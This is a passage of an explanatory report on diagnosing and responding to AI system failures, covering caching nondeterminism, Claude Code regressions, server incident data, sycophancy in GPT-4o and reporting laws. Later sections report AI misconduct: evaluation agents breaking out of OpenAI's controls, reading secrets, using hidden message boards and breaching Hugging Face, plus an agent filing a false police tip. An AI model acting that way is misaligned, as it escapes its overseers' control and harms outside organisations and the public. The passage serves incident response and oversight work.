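Servers are harder to keep constant between runs. They usually save their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested how this caching affects an agent's behaviour, with random sampling switched off and requests sent one at a time. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. With caching, a small Qwen model diverged from its uncached run in 37.4% of episodes at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits. Cached and uncached computation add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly. This occasionally changes a token, which can change an agent's tool call and everything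 it does afterward.

On single maths problems, caching changed answers both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy. But a responder who reruns a failure once and gets a different result has learned very little, and should repeat it with the cache both empty and full. The command to erase the cache may not work, however. In one server program, it reported success but left the cached data in place, so the researchers had to use a setting that forces recomputation.

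According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical noise of this kind affects tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly affects those near 0 or 1. It could therefore explain why an assistant switches between two readings of an order, but it is a poor explanation for an assistant that misreads the order every time.

### Comparing versions and swapping parts

OpenAI's Codex investigation of October 2025 relied heavily on version comparisons. According to Tibo, the team ran evaluations on every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards and found no regression. One update used about 10% fewer tokens with no change in performance. Tests of web search and of two months of prompt changes found no problems either. The team also compared the raw tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions and found two extra newline characters around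 the tool description, which made no difference. Although most of these tests found nothing, each ruled out a possible cause.

Swapping a component is informative only if nothing else changes. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, sampling settings and hardware constant and changed only the inference engine, the program that runs the model on a server. Benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 percentage points. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) attributes roughly 39% of the variability seen with default settings to the engine, and the rest to sampling noise and engines' different defaults. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machine to check its provider has probably changed three things at once, so getting better answers doesn't show that the provider altered the weights.

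Testing a swap in only one direction can also mislead. In the refund case, restoring the old prompt fixed the failure, so the new prompt is necessary for it. But the new prompt may cause the failure only in combination with another recent change, such as a reworded tool description. The engineer can check by putting the new prompt into last month's system. If the assistant misreads the order there too, the new prompt is enough to cause the failure on its own.

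### Halving the changes and removing lines

Once a swap has pointed to a component, the team can search that component's list of changes by repeated halving, testing the version in the middle of the remaining list each time. A list of 64 changes takes six rounds. When a judge searched a trace this way, its mistakes accumulated, but here the team can make each round more accurate by doing more runs. Suppose a bad version fails 70% of the time and a good one 10%, and the team does ten runs per round and calls a version bad after four or more failures. Each round is then right about 99% of the time, and all six are right about 93% of the time, using 60 runs in total. If the success rate had dropped by only three percentage points, each round would need thousands of runs.

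Halving assumes that everyone received the changes in the same order. Companies often break this assumption by using feature flags, switches that turn a change on for only some users. Sixty flags allow more than a billion billion combinations. The Codex team dealt with this by removing over 60 flags and starting to remove 80 more, which seems sensible even if none of them caused the failure.

Ablation, which means removing one part at a time, doesn't require a record of past changes, so it also works on an old, undocumented prompt. However, it can miss the cause when instructions are redundant. If a prompt has two lines with instructions to be brief, deleting either one may change nothing, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that neither caused the failure. Deleting related lines together helps prevent this mistake.

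### Three changes that looked like one decline

Anthropic needed several of these tests in March and April 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic confirmed immediately that its servers and the interface through which developers call the models directly were unaffected. That left the software around the model, where three separate changes were at work:

| Change | In force | Models | Who was exposed | What users noticed |
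|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anyone who kept the default | Less intelligent answers |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anyone who resumed a session after an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users of the new prompt | Worse code |

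On April 1, two of the three problems were active. One affected users on the default effort setting but not those who had set it to high, and the other affected users who came back after a long break, so a user could have had both, one or neither. None of the three was active between April 10 and 16. Pooled complaints would have shown a vague decline that came and went, and in early March Anthropic couldn't tell the reports from normal variation in feedback.

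The effort setting was the easiest of the three to explain because Anthropic had announced the change. It had lowered the default from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Users disagreed with the tradeoff. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and it reversed the decision after a month.

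The bug came from an attempt to save money on idle sessions. Anthropic caches each conversation and drops it from the cache after inactivity, so the first message after a long break is expensive to process. Removing old reasoning was supposed to shorten only that message, but the removal repeated on every later turn, so Claude kept only its most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

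Staff couldn't reproduce this at first for several reasons. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which rarely happens in automated tests. An unrelated server experiment with message queues was running for employees only. Another unrelated change, to how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

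Counting the reasoning blocks in each request, grouped by how long the session had been idle, would probably have exposed the bug much sooner. The same record should include the effort level, the prompt version, and the model that handled each subtask. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions users who found, only through the detailed logs, that Claude Code was passing work to the smaller Haiku model.

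Without such records, even careful measurement of the behaviour may not identify the cause. InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit before researching, and that its reasoning had become shallower. This was good evidence that something had changed, but the audit couldn't easily distinguish lower effort from lost reasoning because either could produce that pattern.

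The length limit in the prompt capped the text between tool calls and also kept final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and Anthropic had tested the limit for several weeks without seeing a regression in its usual evaluations. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, the length limit lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

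Testing many lines on many evaluations will turn up some drops by chance, as testing many slices does, but the same drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation here. Anthropic also says the line caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the same line in an older prompt might not have shown a drop.

Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code changes to its automated code reviewer to see whether it could have caught the bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, in code already known to be faulty, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false warnings the reviewer gives on sound code. Customers also couldn't have used this reviewer in time, because Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug.

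### When the servers are at fault

Most serious server incidents are less subtle. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 high-severity incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025:

| Cause | Share of incidents | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or compute, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 20% | Faulty machines, wrong deployment templates |
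| Model configuration | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers, invalid output |
| Operations | 4% | Faulty rollouts, badly set alerts |

Monitoring detected 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them. Only 28% needed a hotfix, an urgent change to code or configuration. In 48%, the engineers did nothing except watch, often because the problem went away by itself. A quarter of incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April, and longer than 49 hours in May.

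These shares describe failures that servers reported as errors, since all 156 incidents came with an HTTP error code. Only about five involved invalid output. Faults like Anthropic's in 2025 and 2026, in which a server returns a worse answer with a success code, would hardly appear in such a sample. The classification also simplifies incidents with several causes, because the engineers recorded whichever cause came first in the incident's summary.

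Software can look for the faulty machine automatically, and Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, tested 24 methods for doing so. They ran a language model on a small cluster and deliberately caused 120 faults in its three worker programs, 30 each of four types: an overloaded processor, a memory leak, a slow network and a throttled GPU. Each method then ranked six components by suspicion, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. A selection of the results shows how often the first choice was correct:

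| Method | Data it uses | Processor | Memory | Network | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | Measurements such as load and delay | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | The same | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| MM-BARO | Measurements, logs and request traces | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
| TraceRCA | Request traces | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Several methods regularly misidentified the gateway, the program that receives requests and passes them to the workers, as the cause of the failure. When a worker slows down, requests pile up at the gateway, so the symptom is easiest to see there, and people reading a dashboard make the same mistake.

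No method reliably identified the worker with the GPU fault. The researchers halved the GPU's power limit, which slowed the model's output but didn't change the measurements they supplied (how busy the GPU was and how much memory it used). The best score was 37%, from a method that scored 33% on the other three faults. A method could score 33% by naming the same worker every time. A record of how quickly each worker produced tokens might have helped more than a better algorithm, which would not have helped much.

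Even the methods that scored well would probably do worse in practice, because the researchers gave each method the fault's start time, caused only one fault at a time, and left out software bugs and misconfigurations.

### AI assistants that mistake correlation for cause

Many engineers now ask a language model to find the component that failed. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026, Palcuie describes how he does this at Anthropic, where his job is to keep Claude running. He often asks Claude about an incident before he opens a dashboard, but he still thinks it can't be trusted to find causes.

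His main example involves the caching described above. When servers lose their cache, they suddenly have to reprocess the beginnings of a huge number of prompts. On his charts, requests roughly double when errors appear, and then both fall together. Every time he asks Claude to explain such a chart, it concludes that demand has risen and recommends more servers. He warns that a new colleague would readily believe this explanation. He has corrected Claude six or seven times. He could write the right answer into its instructions, but that would fix only this one mistake.

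The chart fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether the cache's hit rate fell before the load rose or whether more people were using the product.

Palcuie is much more impressed by Claude's ability to gather evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked it about a burst of server errors. Claude found the faulty code, noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images, and traced them to about 200 accounts, part of a batch of some 4,000 that had been created at nine a minute. It told him to stop looking at the errors because he was dealing with fraud. Palcuie says that on his own he would have filed an ordinary bug report.

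His team also keeps a log of major changes across the company, and Claude can quickly list those made shortly before an incident. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar success, in which Claude linked about 44 missing software tests to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning. The changes on such a list are only possible causes, and Palcuie says that Claude tends to announce a root cause when it has found three possible ones. If a rollback is easy, he recommends doing it and checking whether the errors fall, which amounts to a swap test on the live system.

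Benchmarks show the same weakness. In one case from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly said that file uploads had failed but blamed a generic backend problem, when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. Its answer still scored well because the scoring rewarded words shared with the correct explanation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) also checks whether a model has collected the evidence for its answer. The most accurate models named the right cause in up to 78% of cases on one test application and 68% on another. But in about three cases in ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without having collected the evidence needed to confirm it, which an engineer couldn't tell from the answer alone.

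Diagnostic tools are improving, and giving models more freedom seems to help. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that models in simple harnesses diagnose faults better than agents with hand-crafted procedures. That fits Palcuie's practice of giving Claude the alert and telling it to be curious.

### When the weights are at fault

If the failure disappears only when the team changes the model, the cause is in the weights, and the team has to find out what training did. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the problem got worse with GPT-5.4. OpenAI split its traffic by the personality that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

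The habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected training rather than just the Nerdy system prompt, which asked for playful language. It compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. To find out why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training. These had increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. Some of the model's outputs later became training data, which spread the habit further. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

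OpenAI found the reward by comparing outputs. Other methods look inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used one to study a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer:

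δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the model's activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The loss rises as the answer becomes less likely, and g describes how the loss changes when the activation changes. Suppose g·d is −0.2 and the feature is 2.5 above its average. Then δ is 0.5, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.5. The score δ is high only if the feature makes the answer more likely and was active at the time. Subtracting the good answer's score from the bad answer's leaves the part specific to the misbehaviour.

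The researchers then tested the 100 highest-scoring features by strengthening or suppressing them while a model generated text. One feature, associated with outrage and provocative language, increased misalignment by 53% in a previously well-behaved model. The same feature ranked highest in a second study, of a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The formula is an approximation, and it can be badly off if g changes a lot between the feature's actual value and its average. Strengthening a feature in a healthy model shows only that it can cause the behaviour, so suppressing it in the faulty model is better evidence that it did. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critique of interpretability research, cites a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. And no one can tell from a feature label such as "provocative" which training data to remove.

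Data attribution methods try to identify which training examples caused a model's behavior. The best-known, the influence function, estimates how a model's predictions would change if it were retrained without a given example. *Concept Influence* (2026) extends this kind of attribution from single outputs to whole concepts. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right examples by training models with and without data that taught a known property. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property. An example can score highly because it shares something else with the test question, such as its topic. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies showing that the scores can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data.

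The surest way to check whether suspected data caused a failure is to remove it and retrain, but the results so far are mixed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a specific fault in the open model OLMo 2 7B, which had begun to comply with certain harmful requests after preference training. Removing the examples that the probe flagged and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tried four families of methods on broader behaviours, and removing the data they selected often worked less well than removing data at random. Perhaps removal works better on narrow faults because they depend on only a few examples, whereas examples throughout the data support broad behaviours. A team that retrains to confirm a diagnosis should also retrain once with the same amount of data removed at random, to tell whether the choice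 of examples made any difference.

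## What responders do with an alert

Responders can rarely wait for a retrained model, or even for 20 reruns of a suspect step, before they act. When the detailed refund alert reached the online shop's on-call engineer shortly after 5 p.m., the assistant had been sending false refund confirmations to about 15 customers an hour for three hours.

### One alert from arrival to closure

The engineer first checks the alert against its quotations, then confirms its high severity rating. This rating is an early guess about how bad things could get if nobody acts, and it should change as responders learn more. If a customer writes that they have already spent the money, the shop should raise the rating.

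Next, the alert goes to one named owner, who stays responsible for the incident until someone else explicitly takes over. The failure's category points to a team, here the people who wrote the new German prompt, but one person is easier to reach and hold to a commitment. Naveed and colleagues point out that monitoring depends on clear responsibilities, access to context and escalation procedures as much as on accurate detectors. In the shop, the engineer may be allowed to restrict refunds, while only the support manager can approve a letter to customers. Working this out at ten past five wastes time, so the shop should already have a list of who may do what, including who can approve a restart.

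Before changing anything, the engineer saves the evidence: the 43 flagged conversations with their tool results, the exact prompt, the version of every component, and a random sample of unflagged refund conversations. A rollback can overwrite some of this, and companies automatically delete many logs after a few days. For assistants that use retrieved documents, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording each document's identity, source and search rank, along with a hash of the passage. A hash is a short code computed from the text that anyone can use later to check whether the passage has changed.

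The copies should be somewhere the agent can't reach. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems. These included credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

The engineer's next step is containment. The narrowest option is to pause a single session. The engineer can also take one tool away from the assistant, require a person's approval whenever it uses that tool, or restrict one segment of the traffic. A new line in the system prompt can suppress a behaviour within minutes, though the model may not always follow it. A rollback restores an earlier version of the prompt, the software or the model. The widest option is to withdraw access by revoking an agent's credentials, suspending a customer's account or taking a model out of service.

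The shop's engineer first stops the harm by replacing the assistant's own refund confirmations in German with a fixed sentence: "We have received your request and will write to you when the money is on its way." The engineer then restores the old German prompt and wants to know whether that ended the failure. If the failure were still going on, the detector would flag about seven conversations in half an hour, so half an hour without a flag would be good evidence that it had ended. But the engineer has to remove the fixed sentence before running this check, at least for some test conversations. While the sentence is in place, the assistant can't make the false statement whatever its prompt contains, so a lack of flags wouldn't show whether restoring the prompt worked.

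The people affected need a notice they can act on. The shop should tell each customer that the refund is still pending, when to expect a decision, and whom to contact if they have already spent the money. A notice that says only "We experienced an issue with our assistant" doesn't help a customer who is about to pay an electrician with a refund that hasn't arrived. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a decent model for a more technical audience. It recommends that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and it gives an address for anyone who thinks they were affected.

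The engineer can close the incident once the false messages have stopped, the customers have heard from the shop and someone is responsible for any remaining work. If the cause is still unknown, the engineer should record that. A few days later, the team reviews what delayed each step, and it can turn the saved conversations into tests. NIST's incident-response guidance, by Nelson and colleagues, treats governing, identifying risks and protecting systems as preparation, and detecting, responding and recovering as the incident response itself. It also advises responders to record what they did and protect the integrity of those records. The team should record false alerts too, because it needs to count them when it next estimates the detector's precision.

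### Matching the action to the alert

A team that decides each of these steps from scratch will decide slowly and inconsistently, so it helps to agree on a table beforehand. In the table below, p is the probability that the alert is real, given everything the responder knows. The boundaries for p are only a starting point.

| Severity if the alert is real | Probably false (p below 5%) | Uncertain (5% to 70%) | Probably real (above 70%) |
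|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: clumsy or irritating answers | Log | Log | Queue for review |
| Moderate: people lose time or have to ask again | Log | Queue for review | Queue for review today; roll back if a recent change looks responsible |
| Serious: people lose money or data but can mostly recover it | Queue for review today | Page someone; pause the session | Page someone; pause the affected sessions; roll back |
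| Extreme: harm that nobody can undo, or a break-in at another organisation | Page someone; pause the session | Page someone; pause the affected sessions; roll back | All of these, and withdraw access |

The table works only if the detector scores severity and confidence separately, because a 3% chance of catastrophe needs a responder the same night, while a minor problem can wait until Monday even if it is certain.

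The bottom-left cell is practical only if such alerts are few. The earlier detector, with 10,090 alerts a day, would page someone every nine seconds. A company with that many alerts has to use a second layer to raise p before paging anyone, or have software respond automatically.

### Why cheap actions need less evidence

The pattern in the table follows from a simple rule. Let H be the harm that an action would prevent if the alert is real, and C the cost of taking the action if the alert is false. Acting is better than doing nothing when

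p × H > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the lowest probability at which the action is worthwhile:

p > C / (H + C)

If C is a hundredth of H, a probability of just over 1% is enough. If they are equal, it takes more than 50%.

The shop can use this to work out how much sooner it could have acted. The detector raised its first flag at 14:05, three hours before the alert went out. Left alone until five o'clock, the failure reached about 45 customers. If each false message costs €20 in staff time and goodwill, an action taken just after 14:05 prevents about €900 of harm. The other costs here are also invented:

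| Action | Cost if the alert is false | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone read the flagged conversation | €2 | 0.2% |
| Use the fixed sentence for German refunds | €30 | 3% |
| Restore the old German prompt | €150 | 14% |
| Send all German conversations to staff | €600 | 40% |
| Switch the assistant off | €9,000 | 91% |

Suppose one in 50 isolated flags like the one at 14:05 has turned out to be the start of a real problem, so p is 2%. That probability is high enough to justify reading the conversation, but not to justify any further response.

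Suppose the detector flags a second German refund conversation within five minutes. In normal conditions it wrongly flags one of these conversations about every 19 hours, so the chance of a false alarm in any five minutes is about 0.44%. During the failure, the chance of at least one flag in five minutes is about 68%, so the second flag is about 150 times as likely if the failure is real. It raises the odds of a real failure from 2:98 to about 3:1, and p from 2% to 76%.

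The 76% figure holds only if false alarms occur independently. If someone had replaced the judge at two o'clock, a cluster of false flags would be quite likely, and the figure would be much too high. The quickest way to check whether the judge changed is to look at the list of versions in the alert.

At 76%, four of the five actions are better than doing nothing, but the rule doesn't determine which of them to take. All four would prevent about the same harm, though reading does so only if the reader then acts. The engineer should use the fixed sentence because, of the actions that stop the false messages by themselves, it does the least harm if the alarm is false. Switching off the whole assistant would also stop them, but a false alarm would then do three hundred times as much harm.

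It is slightly better for the engineer to switch to the fixed sentence before reading the conversations. Reading takes about three minutes, and a real failure costs €5 a minute. With a 76% chance that the failure is real, reading first has an expected cost of 76% of €15, or about €11. Switching first has an expected cost of 24% of €30, or about €7, because there is a 24% chance of a false alarm. Software could therefore make the switch automatically and let the engineer check afterwards. If the harm came more slowly, reading first would be better.

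Reversible actions also limit the harm from a false alarm, because the company can undo them once somebody notices the mistake. Pausing a session delays the user by a few minutes if the reviewer is quick. A suspended account can be restored, but by then the customer may have missed a deadline or left for a competitor. Deleting a model's saved state, or publicly accusing a user of fraud, does its full harm however quickly the company discovers its mistake. A responder who is unsure should look for a version of the action that can be undone.

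For the most severe alerts about its internal models, OpenAI gives responders half an hour after the page to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, it expects them to pause whatever the model is doing. The company eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically. This would save up to half an hour, but every false alarm would then stop some legitimate work, so automatic shutdown would need a more precise detector or a very easy way to resume the work.

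### GPT-4o: the testers had no way to stop the release

OpenAI had a warning about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked the update. It ran its standard evaluations, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

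OpenAI's update had good metrics, but a few people had negative impressions of it. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI let a good A/B test result outweigh its testers' unease, but the result was weaker evidence against their concerns than it appeared. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model should do well in a test of what people like. Suppose a sound update passes such a test 80% of the time and a sycophantic one passes 90% of the time. If the testers' unease had put the chance that the update was sycophantic at 20%, the good result should have raised it to about 22%.

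The decision rule also favoured waiting. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a two-week delay would probably have done little harm, while a fault would reach everyone who used ChatGPT. If a fault would do even ten times as much harm as the delay, a 9% chance of a real problem was enough to justify waiting.

OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related questions. The testers' warning was also vague. Some were concerned about tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the decision-makers were weighing specific numbers against a feeling. A tester who had written "it praised a business plan that I had deliberately made terrible", and attached the transcript, would have been harder to overrule.

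OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which immediately reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because a hasty one could have caused new faults. It is generally a good idea to apply a quick partial fix while a slower, more complete one is under way.

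OpenAI has since committed to treating deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is qualitative, such as testers' unease.

### Hugging Face: two groups knew, and the decision-makers didn't

In the July 2026 incident, by contrast, OpenAI had several alerts. The technical report by OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
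|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | The observation did not reach the leaders who handled the later alerts |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
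| July 5 | An alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software store | They took the store offline, saved its contents and revoked credentials; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began to stop the evaluation |
| July 20 | Evidence connected the agents to a breach that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment; it told the public on July 21 |

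The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post, published the same day as the report, uses "should" instead of "could".

One signal was missing because OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

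The handovers probably caused more delay. One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders on June 27 had traced their alert to it. Yet on July 5, the leaders in charge of the response were still unaware of the board and its importance. They treated the incident as a software compromise and rebuilt the affected software. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the agents had a new one within days.

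The June decision is easier to understand given that the evaluation tested whether models could hack. The person on call would have more or less expected suspicious network activity, so the alert on its own was weak evidence of anything unusual. It would have been alarming when combined with the May observation that agents could reach the internet. If the alert had listed earlier incidents involving the same evaluation or the same software store, one person would have seen both facts.

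Pausing was probably right, even with weak evidence. Suppose a pause would have cost $50,000 in delayed work and idle machines, and a break-in at another company would cost everyone involved $10 million. Both numbers are guesses, but with them a 0.5% chance of a break-in justifies the pause. An on-call engineer may see the choice differently, because they get the complaints about a needless pause but share the blame for a disaster with many others. OpenAI's 30-minute rule should help, as should its plan to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

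All three security alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, came on weekends. People who might have known about the message board were presumably harder to reach then, though OpenAI doesn't blame the timing. Most of the intrusion at Hugging Face also took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

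The last delay was between the two companies. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's models were the intruder. They found out on July 20, when OpenAI sent credentials it had recovered and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face also had the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in its records. If it had that name by July 17 and had mentioned it, the companies might have made the connection three days earlier. Exact identifiers like these are worth exchanging early because two organisations can compare them without first agreeing on what happened.

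OpenAI then widened containment in stages. On July 20 it blocked the evaluation from running. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, and on July 25 it stopped training and running the main model. On July 29 it found and shut down one more copy from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. A company needs to know where all the copies of a model are to withdraw it completely.

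### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune reported that detecting and reporting the tip had taken about two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

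The tip did little damage because it had been marked as spam. That may also be part of the reason nobody noticed sooner, since a detective who had spent a week on a false lead would have complained. There was also no customer in the conversation to become annoyed, so a search based on users' moods would not have found it.

Responders can apply the decision rule only after an alert, and in this case a simple fixed rule could have raised one. Such a rule can record every form that an agent submits to an outside website during a test and queue it for review. These submissions should be rare in most evaluations, so a person could read them all. The fixed rule doesn't need to judge whether the tip was true, because a test agent's message to a police force is worth reviewing either way.

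Detection was only part of the delay that the police complained about. Once Anthropic knew about the tip, only the police could judge whether it had done harm, for instance by checking whether an officer had acted on it. Even if a developer rates such an event as minor and puts it at the bottom of the queue, it should notify the recipient the same day, because this takes only one email and the recipient's records may not last. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations, a very broad containment measure that is practical because no customer depends on those runs.

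### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline. The EU AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and another for systems in high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules and the incident reporting that depends on them.

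| Law | Report goes to | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | January 1, 2027 |
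| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread harm | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

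Companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the code's reporting deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to officials, not the public. OpenAI has signed the code, and in its Frontier Governance Framework it explains how its practices line up with the code and with California's law. The framework covers loss of control as well as risks such as cyberattacks.

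Each deadline runs from the moment the company discovers, determines or becomes aware of something, so the quality of its alerts affects when the clock starts. A company that knows only that "quality is down 2%" has discovered nothing reportable, which gives it an incentive to investigate slowly. If OpenAI became aware of a serious breach on July 20, a five-day deadline would have ended on July 25. But if the compromise of its own software store on July 5 already counted, which is a legal question, the report would have been due on July 10, a day before the break-in at Hugging Face's production systems.

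The laws also differ in how much diagnosis they require. A Californian report contains the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company can fill in most of this from a good alert, but the reasons are harder to give. For example, an event qualifies if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To claim or deny that, someone must first establish what the model did and whether a test had provoked it.

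Reports under the EU code go further, covering the chain of events, the model's part in it, and a root-cause analysis that includes the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The company can leave the cause open in its first report. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. For high-risk systems, the Act itself requires a report once the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Before informing the authorities, providers may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A team that rolls back the system before saving the evidence could break that rule unintentionally.

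The three cases above probably would not require a report in California. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The deception clause might cover some of what the agents did in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI could argue that an evaluation of hacking skills invited it. After another case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. Johnston called for broader laws because "voluntary disclosure has its limits". In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) notes that the EU rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in July, because OpenAI used it only internally.

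### OpenAI's public reports

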